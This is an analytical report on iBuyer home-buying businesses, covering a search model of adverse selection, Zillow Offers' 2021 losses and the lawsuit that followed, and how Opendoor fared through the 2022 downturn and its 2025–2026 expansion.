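The sum covers two types of home, those that need the repair and those that don't, and V is the home's value to the company after purchase. With a lower p, the company earns more on each purchase, but fewer owners accept, and the owners of sound homes are the first to refuse. The trade doesn't collapse entirely because owners in a hurry will sell a sound home at a discount and some people like the convenience.

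An iBuyer's home stands empty until it resells, so nobody has the use of it and a leaking roof can go unnoticed for weeks. Such damage becomes more likely the longer the resale takes, so the company must offer less when the market is slow. Lower offers drive away more owners of sound homes and leave the company with a worse selection. Adverse selection is therefore more severe in an illiquid market, even if the valuation model is as accurate as before.

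Buchak and colleagues took some of the model's numbers from other research and chose the remaining 11 to make the model resemble the 2018 market. They then changed one or occasionally two features of the business or market at a time and calculated the share of home sales that would go to iBuyers.

| Simulated case | iBuyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
| Market as in 2018 | about 5% |
| Purchase takes 25 days instead of 15 | under 1% |
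| Purchase takes 90 days | about 0% |
| Fast purchase, but the signal is wrong a quarter of the time | under 2% |
| Signal carries no information | just over 1% |
| Company rents out its empty homes and avoids unnoticed damage | about 14% |
| Listed homes already sell in about 30 days | close to 0% |

Speed matters most in the model because nearly all of the companies' customers are people in a hurry. Almost 10% of impatient sellers use an iBuyer, compared with fewer than one in a thousand patient ones. Ten extra days of delay would remove most of the business, and even a dealer with perfect information about every home would have almost no customers if it took three months to pay. The company therefore can't solve its information problem by inspecting each house as slowly and carefully as an ordinary buyer would.

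As the signal becomes less accurate, the company lowers its offers, and the share of owners of sound homes who are willing to sell falls by more than a third. In an article for Columbia Business School, Tomasz Piskorski, a third member of the team, writes that an error of just above 5% of a home's value can be enough for the iBuyers' market share to collapse. The 2022 simulations instead measure error as the chance of mistaking a bad home for a good one or the reverse, so the table doesn't show where the 5% threshold falls.

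A company whose AVM has a median error above 5% may still be below that threshold, because iBuyers choose homes that are easier to value than average. The Zestimate's published error of 7.20%, for example, covers off-market homes in general. Also, only errors that the owner can recognise cause adverse selection. If neither side foresees that two rich buyers will bid against each other for the house, the model's error will be large but the owner can't exploit it.

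In the simulation of a hot market, the company buys mostly homes it has overvalued, despite the advantage of quick resales. An ordinary listing finds a buyer in a month, so few other owners will accept a lower price to be paid two weeks sooner. About 80% of the homes that the company believed to be sound needed repairs. Buchak and colleagues see similar conditions in the fast market of 2021, when Zillow kept expanding and then closed its home-buying business after heavy losses, though they decline to speculate on why Zillow chose to expand.

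The paper puts iBuyers' maximum share of transactions at 20% even with perfect technology, though it does not specify what that technology would include. Even a flawless valuation would not help them find a buyer any sooner, and the 2018 data suggest that iBuyers were slightly worse at this than ordinary sellers.

It is harder to judge how much the empty homes matter. In the simulation, renting them out raises the companies' share from 5% to 14%, but the simulation also removes the risk of unnoticed damage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rent. The paper's conclusion calls the lost benefit of having someone live in the home quantitatively unimportant, which is hard to reconcile with an increase that large.

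A later revision by Buchak and colleagues extends the model to other durable goods. Cars are more uniform than houses and easier to price, and dealers can move them to where the buyers are, which may help explain why car dealers are so common. Car dealers may also avoid adverse selection. *Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets*, a study of used-car transactions, found that dealers select cars of higher quality than average. Whether a dealer faces adverse selection therefore depends on how much it can find out before paying.

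### How far to trust the simulations

The model reproduces the finding that iBuyers buy less where prices are hard to predict. But the economists chose the model's numbers partly to match this pattern, so the match is not independent support for the theory. A fairer test is whether the model predicts a pattern they did not fit it to.

The paper compares its model's predictions with what happened to prices and selling times after iBuyers arrived in an area. The model got the direction right for both, but its predicted effects were far too small. In the model, iBuyers reach 4.88% of sales and raise house prices by 0.8%, or about 0.16% for each percentage point of market share. The estimate from the data was 1.4% per point, more than eight times as large. The paper gives the model's figure as 1.6% and treats the two as close, but 0.8 divided by 4.88 is 0.16, so the paper seems to have misplaced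 the decimal point. The model also predicts that iBuyers raise the share of listings that sell within two weeks by 0.14%, while the estimate from the data was 1.57%, about eleven times as large.

The model fits the 2018 market more closely, but unevenly. It matches the companies' market share and their time to resell almost exactly. But the economists assumed that the lower half of asking prices came from impatient sellers, and those prices were 3.5% below the rest in the data, compared with 0.14% in the model. This is a weakness because nearly everyone who sells to iBuyers in the simulations is impatient. The economists also guessed that half of all sellers are impatient, although the main results change little if the share is 25% or 15%.

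The size of the hidden fault is another reason for caution. To match the data, the model needs a fault that costs only $1,490 to repair, or 0.6% of the typical asking price, and a signal that is wrong three times in a thousand. Buchak and colleagues take this as a sign that iBuyers were remarkably good at valuing homes, and that small errors matter a great deal when margins are thin. But these numbers describe homes that the companies had already chosen because they were easy to value. They note that errors could be much larger elsewhere. The simulations can suggest whether iBuyers would do better or worse in a district of old farmhouses, but not by how much.

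House prices in the five markets mostly held steady or rose between 2013 and 2018, so the economists say it is unclear how the business would fare in a downturn. Falling prices could stop it by making homes slower to resell and harder to value, or bring in more owners desperate for a quick sale. Most iBuyers suspended buying early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when home sales dropped. This fits the model's prediction for a slow market, but companies would also have stopped buying if they had no idea what homes would be worth in three months.

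The search model can't distinguish between these two reasons because it assumes a steady state, in which the general level of prices doesn't change between purchase and resale. The company can therefore only be wrong about the individual house. A real iBuyer must also forecast the price level several months ahead. If that forecast is too high, the company overpays for sound homes as well as faulty ones, and it can lose money on its whole stock even if no owner is hiding anything.

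## Zillow Offers, 2018 to 2021

Zillow launched its own iBuyer, Zillow Offers, in April 2018. The business bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. Zillow told investors that its experience of valuing homes by algorithm would give it an advantage, and it set a target of 5,000 purchases a month. Three and a half years later Zillow closed the business, with about 10,000 unsold homes on its books and contracts to buy thousands more.

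Much of what outsiders know about how the business worked internally comes from Jaeger v. Zillow, a lawsuit in which shareholders accuse the company of misleading them. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024) summarises their complaint, and Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a June 2026 request to the Supreme Court, gives the company's version. The complaint and the petition are both partisan, and no court has decided which is right.

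### Forecasting a resale price

Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, wanted Zillow Offers to be a market maker, a dealer that earns a small, steady margin for always being ready to buy and sell. He described the plan on the November 2, 2021 earnings call, in which Zillow (2021) explained the closure. Zillow had to forecast home prices three to six months ahead. It also publicly aimed to keep its average return on a home, after the costs of buying, renovating, holding and selling it, within two percentage points of break-even. The low margin was deliberate because Zillow wanted volume, and it argues in its petition that a bigger margin would have sent sellers elsewhere.

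Forecasting a resale price is a different task from estimating what a home is worth today, which is all a Zestimate does. The resale price also depends on what the market does in the meantime:

resale price = value today × (1 + price growth until resale)

Suppose a company's AVM correctly values a home at $400,000 while local prices are rising by 20% a year. If that continues, the home will sell for about $438,000 in six months, so the company pays $410,000, leaving $28,000 for repairs, selling costs and interest. But growth slows to 8% a year after the purchase, and the home sells for about $416,000. That leaves only $6,000 for those costs, so the company loses money even though the AVM was right and prices rose.

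Random errors in the values of individual homes mostly cancel out over thousands of purchases, but buying more homes doesn't offset a growth forecast that is too high, because the forecast raises the price of every home the company buys that month.

Zestimates became more accurate after Zillow adopted a neural network in June 2021, but the company overpaid for thousands of homes that summer. The difference between estimating a home's current value and anticipating future prices came up in the lawsuit. Jeremy Jaeger, the lead plaintiff, testified that he had trusted the Zestimate, but Judge Thomas Zilly remarked that Jaeger hadn't said whether he thought it was useful for anticipating future prices.

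### The acceleration in 2021

Zillow Offers was still fairly small at the start of 2021. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* lists inventory of $491 million at the end of 2020. According to the complaint, Zillow was falling behind other iBuyers by then, and it started a programme called Project Ketchup to buy homes faster.

Before Project Ketchup, the investors allege, Zillow based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of specialist pricing analysts. Under the project, purchasing managers systematically added an adjustment, called an overlay, to the algorithm's price. Overlays went as high as 7%, or $28,000 on a $400,000 home. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow gave its contractors less renovation work on each home and paid them lower rates.

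The first three months of 2021 were Zillow's most profitable quarter ever, with net income of $52 million, according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). From April to June, the homes it resold returned an average of 5.76% above break-even. According to the complaint, Zillow then credited the surge in purchases to strong demand and better pricing models, including the new neural Zestimate, and did not mention overlays.

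Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes between July and September and sold only 3,032. It bought about 3,200 homes a month, less than two-thirds of its target. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* counts 27,244 US homes sold to iBuyers in the quarter, so Zillow bought more than a third of them. By September 30 its inventory had reached $3.76 billion, more than seven times the figure nine months earlier.

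### From the October pause to the closure

On October 17, 2021, Bloomberg reported that Zillow Offers would stop making new purchases for the rest of the year, and Zillow confirmed this the next day. It would sign no new contracts to buy homes but still had to complete the purchases it had already agreed to (National Mortgage Professional, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, 2021). Zillow blamed a backlog of renovations and shortages of labour and supplies, and gave no sign that it had paid too much for homes.

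Two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that Zillow was asking less than it had paid for many of its homes. Zillow's petition gives the share as 66%. On November 1 Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. The next day Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and lay off a quarter of its staff of more than 6,400. Stempel (2026) reports in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* that Zillow's shares fell 32% in two days.

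In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) recorded an inventory write-down of $304 million, an accounting loss on unsold homes that it judged to be worth less than they had cost. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had agreed to buy but didn't yet own. On the earnings call, management added that severance pay, cancelled leases and other costs of shutting down Zillow Offers would come to another $175 million to $230 million.

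### How much Zillow lost

The $304 million write-down was a forecast, since most of the homes had not been sold. For each home, Zillow compared what it had spent on the purchase and renovation with the price it now expected, minus selling costs. Even a home expected to resell for what Zillow had spent on it would therefore produce a write-down. The total was about 7.5% of what Zillow had spent on its whole stock of homes.

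The fourth quarter went better than Zillow had expected. In a letter to shareholders, Zillow (2022) reported write-downs of $93 million, less than half the low end of its November forecast, because resale prices were higher than it had assumed. The total in the letter for the two quarters is $405 million, although the $304 million for the third quarter and the $93 million for the fourth add up to $397 million. Zillow had also expected to sell about 5,000 homes in the fourth quarter and sold 8,353.

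The homes Zillow sold in the fourth quarter lost an average of $24,738 each before interest. That was 6.19% of revenue, within the 5% to 7% range Zillow had forecast.

In 2021, the division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax. Write-downs made up less than half of this loss. The division lost $118 million in the first half of the year even though its homes were reselling well above break-even, because the return on each home excludes overheads such as head-office staff and software. In February 2022, Zillow expected to complete the wind-down in the second half of that year and expected the whole process to bring in more cash than it used.

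### The company's explanation: unpredictable prices

Barton's explanation was that home prices had proved too hard to forecast. Inman's *Zillow to shut down iBuying program Zillow Offers* (2021) quotes him telling investors that Zillow's error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible". The returns partly support his explanation, since they swung 12 percentage points in six months, from 5.76% above break-even in the second quarter to 6.19% below it in the fourth.

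Other forecasters also had trouble. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing-data company Zonda, says that "COVID broke our models" and that it was no great surprise that they failed to predict prices. The median markup on homes that iBuyers resold fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in a single quarter, according to Zillow's iBuyer report, and in several cities the typical home sold at a loss. These figures include Zillow's own sales, so they aren't independent evidence, but they suggest that the slowdown affected other iBuyers too.

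Zillow's revised forecast may be better evidence. In November 2021 the company had strong reason to examine its homes closely and no longer had to win over sellers, yet it forecast fourth-quarter write-downs more than two and a half times as large as the actual ones. The forecast isn't conclusive, because a company closing a business may prefer to announce too large a loss and report good news later.

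House prices kept rising in the summer of 2021, but more slowly, which was not very unusual. On the November call, an analyst noted that the main price indexes were still going up and asked how much of the problem was due to the forecasts and how much to the market. Management blamed the forecasts. Zillow's models had failed to keep up when price growth accelerated, and then growth slowed sharply. A slowdown after record growth is one of the first things a forecaster should allow for, even if nobody could have known the month.

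Barton told analysts that Zillow could solve the forecasting problem in most markets. He worried more that the business had to become much bigger to make a consistent profit, and he talked about what would happen at ten or twenty times its current size. Ten times the third-quarter write-down would have been about $3 billion, and Zillow had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. So a forecasting error that the company could survive in 2021 might have ruined it at the scale it was aiming for.

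### The investors' explanation: overlays

Zillow and its investors agree that people adjusted the algorithm's prices by hand, but disagree about why. In its petition, Zillow maintains that prices were rising so fast that it would have offered owners too little without the adjustments. When growth slowed in the summer of 2021, the adjustments "began to overshoot the mark". The investors allege that Zillow overruled its algorithm to buy more homes while telling them the algorithm had improved.

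Zillow may have raised its offers for both reasons management gave on the call: its models had lagged behind prices, and it had decided to grow after a strong first quarter. The second-quarter results fit the first reason. If homes resold for 5.76% more than was needed to break even, the earlier offers had probably been too low, and raising them was sensible. But the offers had to come down again when the market slowed. A model refitted to recent sales lowers offers automatically, though slowly, whereas an overlay stays in place until a manager removes it.

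The investors' best evidence is that the overpayments and the overlays were similar in size. By their account, Zillow disclosed in November that it had overpaid by 5% to 7% on average, which is about the size of the overlays. The District Court repeated this comparison when it let the investors sue as a group. The similarity is suggestive, but 7% was the largest overlay, and the average may have been much smaller. In the worked example above, slower growth made the resale price 5% lower than forecast even with no overlay.

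Overlays of at most 7% can't explain the whole 12-point swing in the return, though they could explain half of it. If prices had stopped exceeding Zillow's forecasts, the return would have fallen from 5.76% to about zero, and an average overlay of 6% would then have lowered it to about −6%. But the forecasts could also have gone from too low to too high without overlays.

Zillow's purchase records could show whether the overlays or the forecast caused most of the loss. One could compare homes that Zillow bought in the same city in the same month, with and without an overlay. If the homes without an overlay roughly broke even, the overlays caused most of the loss. If they lost nearly as much as the others, the forecast did.

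### The renovation backlog

Zillow and the investors also agree that Zillow had a backlog of unrenovated homes. Zillow blamed an industry-wide labour shortage and admitted that it had overestimated how quickly it could expand its own operations. The investors allege that Zillow caused much of the backlog by cutting contractors' pay and the amount of work on each home, so that many contractors took fewer jobs or refused new ones.

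The labour shortage was real, but Zillow's later results suggest that it was not the only limit. In the fourth quarter, after the pause, Zillow started 49% more renovations than in the third and completed 39% more. Either workers became easier to find or Zillow managed and paid for the work differently. The letter to shareholders does not explain the improvement.

The backlog can't account for much of the unsold stock. Zillow's home-selling division took in $1.2 billion in the third quarter, about $260 million less than the midpoint of its forecast, and the company attributed the shortfall mainly to renovation and resale delays. At roughly $387,000 a home, the shortfall equals about 700 sales. Zillow bought 6,648 more homes than it sold in the quarter, so even with those sales the stock would have grown by almost 6,000.

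A backlog makes an existing overpayment more expensive because the company pays interest, tax and insurance for longer, though it does not make a home worth less than its purchase price. It also means that the result of an offer based on a resale in four months depends on the market in seven or eight, which Zillow had never planned to predict.

### Adverse selection

Another possible cause, suggested by Buchak and colleagues, is that owners of homes with hidden faults are the most likely to accept an algorithm's offer. The only relevant figure from Zillow is Barton's statement on the call that about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold their home to Zillow. He said the other 90% tended to be disappointed.

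So few owners accepted Zillow's offers that the homes it bought could have differed greatly from the homes it bid on. But owners refuse offers not only when the price is too low, but also when the fee is too high, they are in no hurry, or they only wanted a free valuation, so the acceptance rate doesn't show which homes Zillow ended up with.

The timing also counts against adverse selection as the main cause. Owners also knew about defects such as leaking roofs in the spring, when Zillow was making 5.76%. If overlays raised the offers, they should have persuaded more owners of sound homes to sell, improving the mix of homes while reducing the margin on each.

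The argument fits the timing better if owners knew more than Zillow about the market, and not only about their own houses. An owner who sees a neighbour's house sit unsold in July can tell that the market is cooling before the algorithm's estimates reflect it. If Zillow's offer is still based on spring growth, it will be too high, and the owner will be more likely to accept it, whatever the condition of the house. This could help explain why purchases surged during the slowdown, but it is conjecture, and the overlays would have produced the same surge.

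A combination of causes seems to fit the evidence best. The model lagged behind a rising market, managers raised the model's prices, and Zillow bought as fast as it could while growth was slowing. The backlog then kept Zillow from reselling the homes quickly. Hidden faults in the homes may have added to the losses, but Zillow's figures can be explained without them.

### When the warning signs appeared

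The first sign that Zillow's forecasts were failing by its own standard came in the spring of 2021, when its return of 5.76% was almost three times the upper limit of its target range. Investors could have seen this in August. Because the forecasting error made money, it was easy to mistake for success, and Zillow responded by expanding.

The second sign was the slowdown in price growth over the summer. Zillow could have noticed it before reselling its own homes, because other homes in the same neighbourhoods were selling every week. It already used such sales to update its Zestimates, and it could have used them to revalue the homes it owned. The third sign was the growing number of unsold homes. Zillow's managers must have known each week that they were buying three homes for every one they sold, but investors learned the third-quarter totals only on November 2.

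Outsiders could detect Zillow's overpayment by comparing its asking prices with purchase records. If a renovated home was listed for less than Zillow had paid, they could see a likely loss months before it appeared in the accounts. KeyBanc's analysts made this comparison for many homes. Zillow argued in court that this information was already public, but the appeal judges thought it had not been widely discussed or accessible before KeyBanc's report. Homes waiting for renovation had no asking price, so the backlog also hid some of the overpayment.

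The overlays remained undisclosed the longest. By Zillow's account, it revealed them only on November 9 and 17, after announcing the closure.

The losses took longest to show up in actual sale prices, because Zillow's results covered only the homes it had resold. It started the third quarter with somewhat more than 3,000 homes and sold 3,032 during it, so it could have bought every home it sold that quarter before July. The quarter's results could therefore have shown almost nothing about the 9,680 homes it bought between July and September. At that quarter's rate of sale, the 10,000 homes it held at the end would have taken about ten months to sell.

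This delay is especially risky for a company that is expanding fast. Suppose a company starts to overpay in January, takes six months to resell each home, and buys 1,000 homes a quarter. By the end of September, when it has resold the homes it bought in the first quarter, it has overpaid for 3,000 homes. If it instead doubles its purchases every quarter, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, it has overpaid for 7,000 homes by then but has still resold only the first 1,000.

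Unlike an assessor in a neighbourhood with four sales a month, Zillow had plenty of sale prices. With some 3,000 resales in a quarter, chance would have moved the average error by only about 0.2%, even if individual prices scattered by 10% around the forecast. Its problem was that most of these prices related to decisions it had made months earlier, in a different market and possibly under different pricing rules.

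The write-down was supposed to deal with this delay, since accounting rules require a company to recognise an expected loss before it sells the goods. But to know a loss is coming, the company has to estimate the selling price. If it uses the same optimistic forecast that produced the offer, the accounts won't show the overpayment either.

### Jaeger v. Zillow

The lawsuit began on November 16, 2021, two weeks after the closure. The investors accuse Zillow, Barton, finance chief Allen Parker and another executive, Jeremy Wacksman, of securities fraud. They allege that in August and September 2021 the defendants praised Zillow's improved pricing models while concealing the overlays. They also allege that the defendants attributed lower renovation costs to "durable operational improvements" when Zillow was doing less work on the homes and paying contractors less. Zillow denies fraud.

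Judge Zilly largely denied Zillow's motion to dismiss the case, according to Hagens Berman (2024), the law firm that represents the investors. On August 23, 2024, he certified a class, allowing one lawsuit on behalf of all investors who bought Zillow shares between August 5 and November 2, 2021, and lost money as a result of the alleged deception.

The investors' case depends on the share price falling once the truth came out. On appeal, Zillow pointed out that the announcements in October and November didn't mention overlays or contractors' pay. It argued that the price fell because Zillow was closing a large business, so the fall couldn't show what investors would have done in August if they had known about the overlays.

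On September 26, 2025, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit allowed the class action against Zillow to proceed. In their *Memorandum* (2025), they reasoned that a later announcement doesn't have to mention the hidden fact directly, as long as it reveals something that makes the earlier statements misleading. Zillow had spoken of progress with its pricing models in the summer of 2021, then closed the business because it couldn't forecast prices. The judges found that the two statements matched closely enough. They did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud.

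The same court refused to rehear the case in January 2026, and Zillow petitioned the Supreme Court. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026) shows that on October 5, 2026, the justices declined to hear the case. On October 28 Zillow announced a $212.5 million cash settlement, equal to a little more than half of its 2021 write-downs. Stempel reports that insurance will cover about $48 million and that Zillow admitted no wrongdoing.

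The settlement still needs the court's approval, and none had been reported by early December 2026. Hagens Berman (2026) announced that it would first ask for preliminary approval. Class members will then be able to object or opt out before the judge makes a final decision.

A settlement is poor evidence for either account of what went wrong. Zillow had told the Supreme Court that companies often settle weak claims because a loss at trial could cost billions, and the investors also had reasons to prefer a guaranteed payment to a trial. The judge had scheduled the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. If he approves the settlement, the trial won't take place, and the public may never learn how much of the loss came from homes with an overlay.

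## Opendoor through a falling market

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, went through the same slowdown as Zillow Offers in the summer of 2021 and stayed in business. Comparing the two helps separate Zillow's own mistakes from the risks any company runs when it buys homes using an AVM.

### The two companies in 2021

Opendoor (2022) reported that it bought about 15,200 homes and sold 5,988 between July and September 2021. It bought 2.5 homes for every one it sold, compared with 3.2 at Zillow, so both companies' inventories were growing fast. But Opendoor wrote down its unsold homes by $31 million, about 0.5% of what it had spent on them, while Zillow's write-down was $304 million, or about 7.5%.

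Opendoor judges its resales by contribution margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of buying, renovating, holding and selling the homes it sold in the period. The measure leaves out interest and head-office costs. Opendoor's margin fell from 10.6% in the first half of 2021 to 7.5% in the third quarter, so the slowdown affected the company too. Zillow's similar measure fell much further, from 5.76% in the second quarter to −6.19% in the fourth.

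Later sales support Opendoor's small write-down, which on its own might only have reflected the company's optimism. Opendoor began 2022 with $6.1 billion of unsold homes, and over the next six months it earned $9.3 billion in revenue at a contribution margin of 8.1%. Many of the homes it sold in those months must have been bought in the second half of 2021, so on the whole those purchases seem to have paid off.

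This is good evidence against the idea that Zillow failed because algorithms can't price houses well enough to trade in them. Opendoor used one in the same months on a larger stock of homes. Its algorithm wasn't necessarily better than Zillow's, because resale profits also depend on how much a company deducts from its estimate before making an offer. In 2022 Opendoor aimed for a contribution margin of 4% to 6%, according to AllMind AI's *OPEN Q3 2022 Earnings Call*, while Zillow had aimed to stay within two points of break-even. With these targets, a valuation 5% too high would leave Opendoor roughly even and Zillow with a loss of about 5%. Zillow's managers had also added overlays to the algorithm's prices.

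Opendoor was also lucky with its timing. American house prices kept rising until the middle of 2022. Zillow was closing its home-buying business and sold more than 8,000 homes in the last quarter of 2021, whereas Opendoor could hold its homes into the spring. Some of the homes Zillow sold at a loss might have made money six months later.

### Margins after the turn

Mortgage rates roughly doubled during 2022, many buyers withdrew, and prices began to fall in the summer. The table compares Opendoor's resales before and after the decline began.

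| Period | Homes sold | Contribution margin | Contribution per home | Write-downs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | 5,943 | 10.6% | $34,000 | $1 million |
| July–September 2021 | 5,988 | 7.5% | $28,000 | $31 million |
| January–June 2022 | 23,151 | 8.1% | $33,000 | $90 million |
| July–September 2022 | 8,520 | −0.7% | −$3,000 | $573 million |

Opendoor's net loss in the third quarter of 2022 was $928 million, more than 17 times its second-quarter loss, according to The Real Deal's *Opendoor posts nearly $1B loss* (2022). It had lost only $26 million in the first half of the year, so it must have made a small profit in the first quarter.

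Opendoor lost an average of only $3,000 on each home it sold that summer. Most of its losses came from writing down the homes it still owned. The write-down averaged $34,000 for each of the 16,873 homes in stock at the end of September, or about 8.5% of what Opendoor had spent on them, slightly more than Zillow's 7.5% a year earlier. At least half of these homes dated from before July, since Opendoor had owned about 17,000 homes at the end of June and sold only 8,520 during the quarter.

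Opendoor assumed in its write-down that prices would keep falling and might fall faster, The Real Deal reported. The sum also covered projected losses without any offset, according to National Mortgage News' *Opendoor writes down home inventory by $573 million in slump*. Accounting rules don't let a company offset an expected loss on one unsold house with an expected gain on another, so the $573 million may overstate what Opendoor expected to lose on its entire inventory.

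### How five months turn a correct valuation into a loss

In May, an AVM correctly values a house at its current market price of $400,000. The company assumes prices will stay level until it resells the house in October. It makes an offer that brings its total outlay, including repairs, holding and selling costs, to $380,000, which would leave a margin of 5%. Prices then fall 7%, so the house sells for $372,000 and the company loses $8,000.

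An ordinary accuracy measure, such as the AVM's median error, would not show this loss, because it compares each estimate with a sale made at about the same time. The AVM valued the house accurately in May. By October, the company had refitted it to newer sales, so its estimate of $372,000 was accurate too. The company's mistake was to assume that October's prices would match May's.

The company could test the assumption by comparing each resale with the price it forecast when it made the offer. But the newest resales in May are of homes it bought around December. If prices rose by 8% over the winter and spring, those homes sold for 8% more than the company had forecast, and the test makes its offers look too cautious. If the company corrected for this, it would raise its offers just before prices fall. The first resales to reflect the full five-month decline come in October, after the company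 has spent five months buying other homes on the same assumption.

More resales would not have helped much, because all the homes had gone through the same rising market. Ten thousand resales from one good year test the AVM's values of individual houses ten thousand times, but they test the forecast of the general price level only about once. Opendoor started in 2014 and had never traded through a long national fall in prices. Its chief executive, Eric Wu, called the change of 2022 a "once-in-forty-years market transition". If such changes are that rare, anticipating them is like valuing homes in a thin market, because the model has few past cases to learn from, however many houses the company sells.

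The delay is also why selling quickly matters so much. At the same rate of decline, prices would have fallen only 2.8% after two months, so the house would have sold for $388,800 and the company would have made $8,800.

### Faster sales and lower offers

Opendoor responded in 2022 by cutting the prices of its older homes and accepting the losses. Management said on a call published by AllMind AI that it was selling these homes more than twice as fast, relative to the market, as a quarter earlier, and that it expected about 65% of them to be sold or under contract by the end of the year. On new purchases, Opendoor widened its spread, the gap between what it pays for a home and what it expects to sell it for. It expected homes it made offers on in the third quarter to return to its target margin of 4% to 6%.

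Fewer owners sold to Opendoor on these terms. It bought 8,380 homes in the third quarter, 45% fewer than a year before, and at the end of September it had contracts to buy only 2,259 more, a drop of 64%. Its inventory of homes still barely shrank over the summer because it bought almost as many as it sold, presumably in part under contracts it had signed before lowering its offers. RISMedia (2022) reported that Opendoor also cut 18% of its jobs.

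Opendoor forecast a fourth-quarter loss of $335 million to $355 million before interest, tax and certain other items, or about 14% of expected revenue, up from 6.3% in the third quarter. Such an increase would be expected if many of the homes bought near the peak were still unsold.

Opendoor could absorb these losses because it had enough capital. Shareholders' equity, the value of what a company owns minus what it owes, fell by a third in nine months, from $2.25 billion to $1.49 billion. Its balance sheets imply that it lost about $1.1 billion more between October 2022 and the end of 2024. In the article for Columbia Business School, Piskorski writes that Opendoor's net losses have generally been 5% to 15% of revenue. The property company Redfin closed its iBuyer in 2022. Investors and lenders kept funding Opendoor, so its survival doesn't show that its business worked.

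### The investor suit and the FTC case

Opendoor's shareholders also sued over a pricing algorithm. Their original complaint, from October 2022, alleged that the algorithm could not adjust accurately to changing house prices across different market conditions, and that Opendoor had overstated the advantages it gave the company. The case concerned the documents for share issues in 2020, when Opendoor went public by merging with a blank-check company (a listed shell that exists to buy a private business), and in 2021, when it made a public offering.

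On January 7, 2026, Judge Michael Liburdi of the federal district court in Arizona gave final approval to a $39 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor's $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). A quarter of the money goes to the investors' lawyers. The settlement doesn't establish whether the allegations were true.

Zillow's investors had complained that managers overruled the algorithm, while Opendoor's complained that the algorithm could not adjust to a changing market. Both complaints could be justified, since a model that lags behind the market needs correcting and the people who correct it can make mistakes. Opendoor's losses in 2022 are consistent with the allegation but don't prove it. The question in court was what Opendoor had told investors beforehand, and a company that described its algorithm honestly can still lose money in a sudden downturn.

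In August 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Opendoor of misleading homeowners by claiming they would make more money selling to it than on the open market, when most made thousands of dollars less. Opendoor disputed the allegations but agreed to pay $62 million and stop making such claims.

### New management and a second expansion

Opendoor bought 1,169 homes in the third quarter of 2025, less than a tenth of its purchases in the same quarter of 2021. Its shares were at risk of being delisted from Nasdaq that summer. Real Estate News (2025) reports that the chief executive, Carrie Wheeler, stepped down under pressure from investors and Kaz Nejatian replaced her a few weeks later. The co-founders Eric Wu and Keith Rabois also returned.

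The new management rejected the cautious approach that Opendoor had adopted in 2022. Nejatian called it "a bad strategy" to slow purchases just to buy at a wide spread, RISMedia reported. Christy Schwartz, another executive, told investors that the company was still clearing homes chosen under a policy that put "spread over quality", according to The Motley Fool's *Opendoor (OPEN) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Her account fits adverse selection, since a wide spread can protect a company against a fall in prices but leave it with worse houses. But new managers have a reason to blame the old policy.

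In its results statement, *Q3 2025 Open House*, Opendoor presented the new plan as a turn to software and AI. It now reports its new purchase contracts every week, but discloses much less about how its "automated pricing and valuation technology" sets its offers. Outsiders can therefore see how fast it is buying long before they can tell whether it overpaid.

The next table combines figures from Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026). Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of the homes sold and any write-downs, as a share of revenue. The last column gives the share of Opendoor's listed homes that had been on the market for more than 120 days.

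| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Gross margin | Listed over 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 1,757 | 4,299 | 8.2% | 36% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 7.2% | 51% |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 7.7% | 33% |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 10.0% | 10% |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 9.7% | 9% |
| Q3 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | 3.7% | 18% |

The contribution margin also recovered, from 1.0% at the end of 2025 to 5.8% in the second quarter of 2026. In August 2026 Opendoor told investors that projecting that quarter's volumes and margins forward would give a profit on its adjusted measure, which excludes stock awards and write-downs on unsold homes. It added that this did not depend on "a housing-market recovery".

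The projection had the same weakness as Zillow's results in 2021. Opendoor started the quarter with 3,420 homes and sold only 2,339, so the 5.8% margin may not have reflected any of the 4,378 homes it bought that quarter.

The fall in the share of slow-selling homes also doesn't by itself show that homes were selling faster, because buying more homes adds new listings, which lower the share of old ones. Similarly, the 51% share in late 2025 was inflated because Opendoor had bought so few homes. But in the third quarter of 2026 the share doubled to 18% while purchases were still growing, which suggests that homes were taking longer to sell.

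That quarter Opendoor lost $218 million, including $96 million in stock awards and a $53 million write-down. Without the write-down, its gross margin would have been about 9%. As in 2022, most of the price declines it recorded were on homes it had not yet sold, though this write-down was only about 2% of the value of its inventory. 24/7 Wall St. reported that management blamed a slower housing market and said the company was behind on its profit goal.

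Opendoor's smaller rival Offerpad responded to the same market by buying less. *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Johansen, 2026) reports that a rapid rise in mortgage rates late in the quarter slowed home sales, and that Offerpad's revenue of $78.1 million fell short of its forecast of at least $90 million. Opendoor had agreed to buy many of its homes before rates rose, so its larger purchases don't necessarily mean that it ignored the warning.

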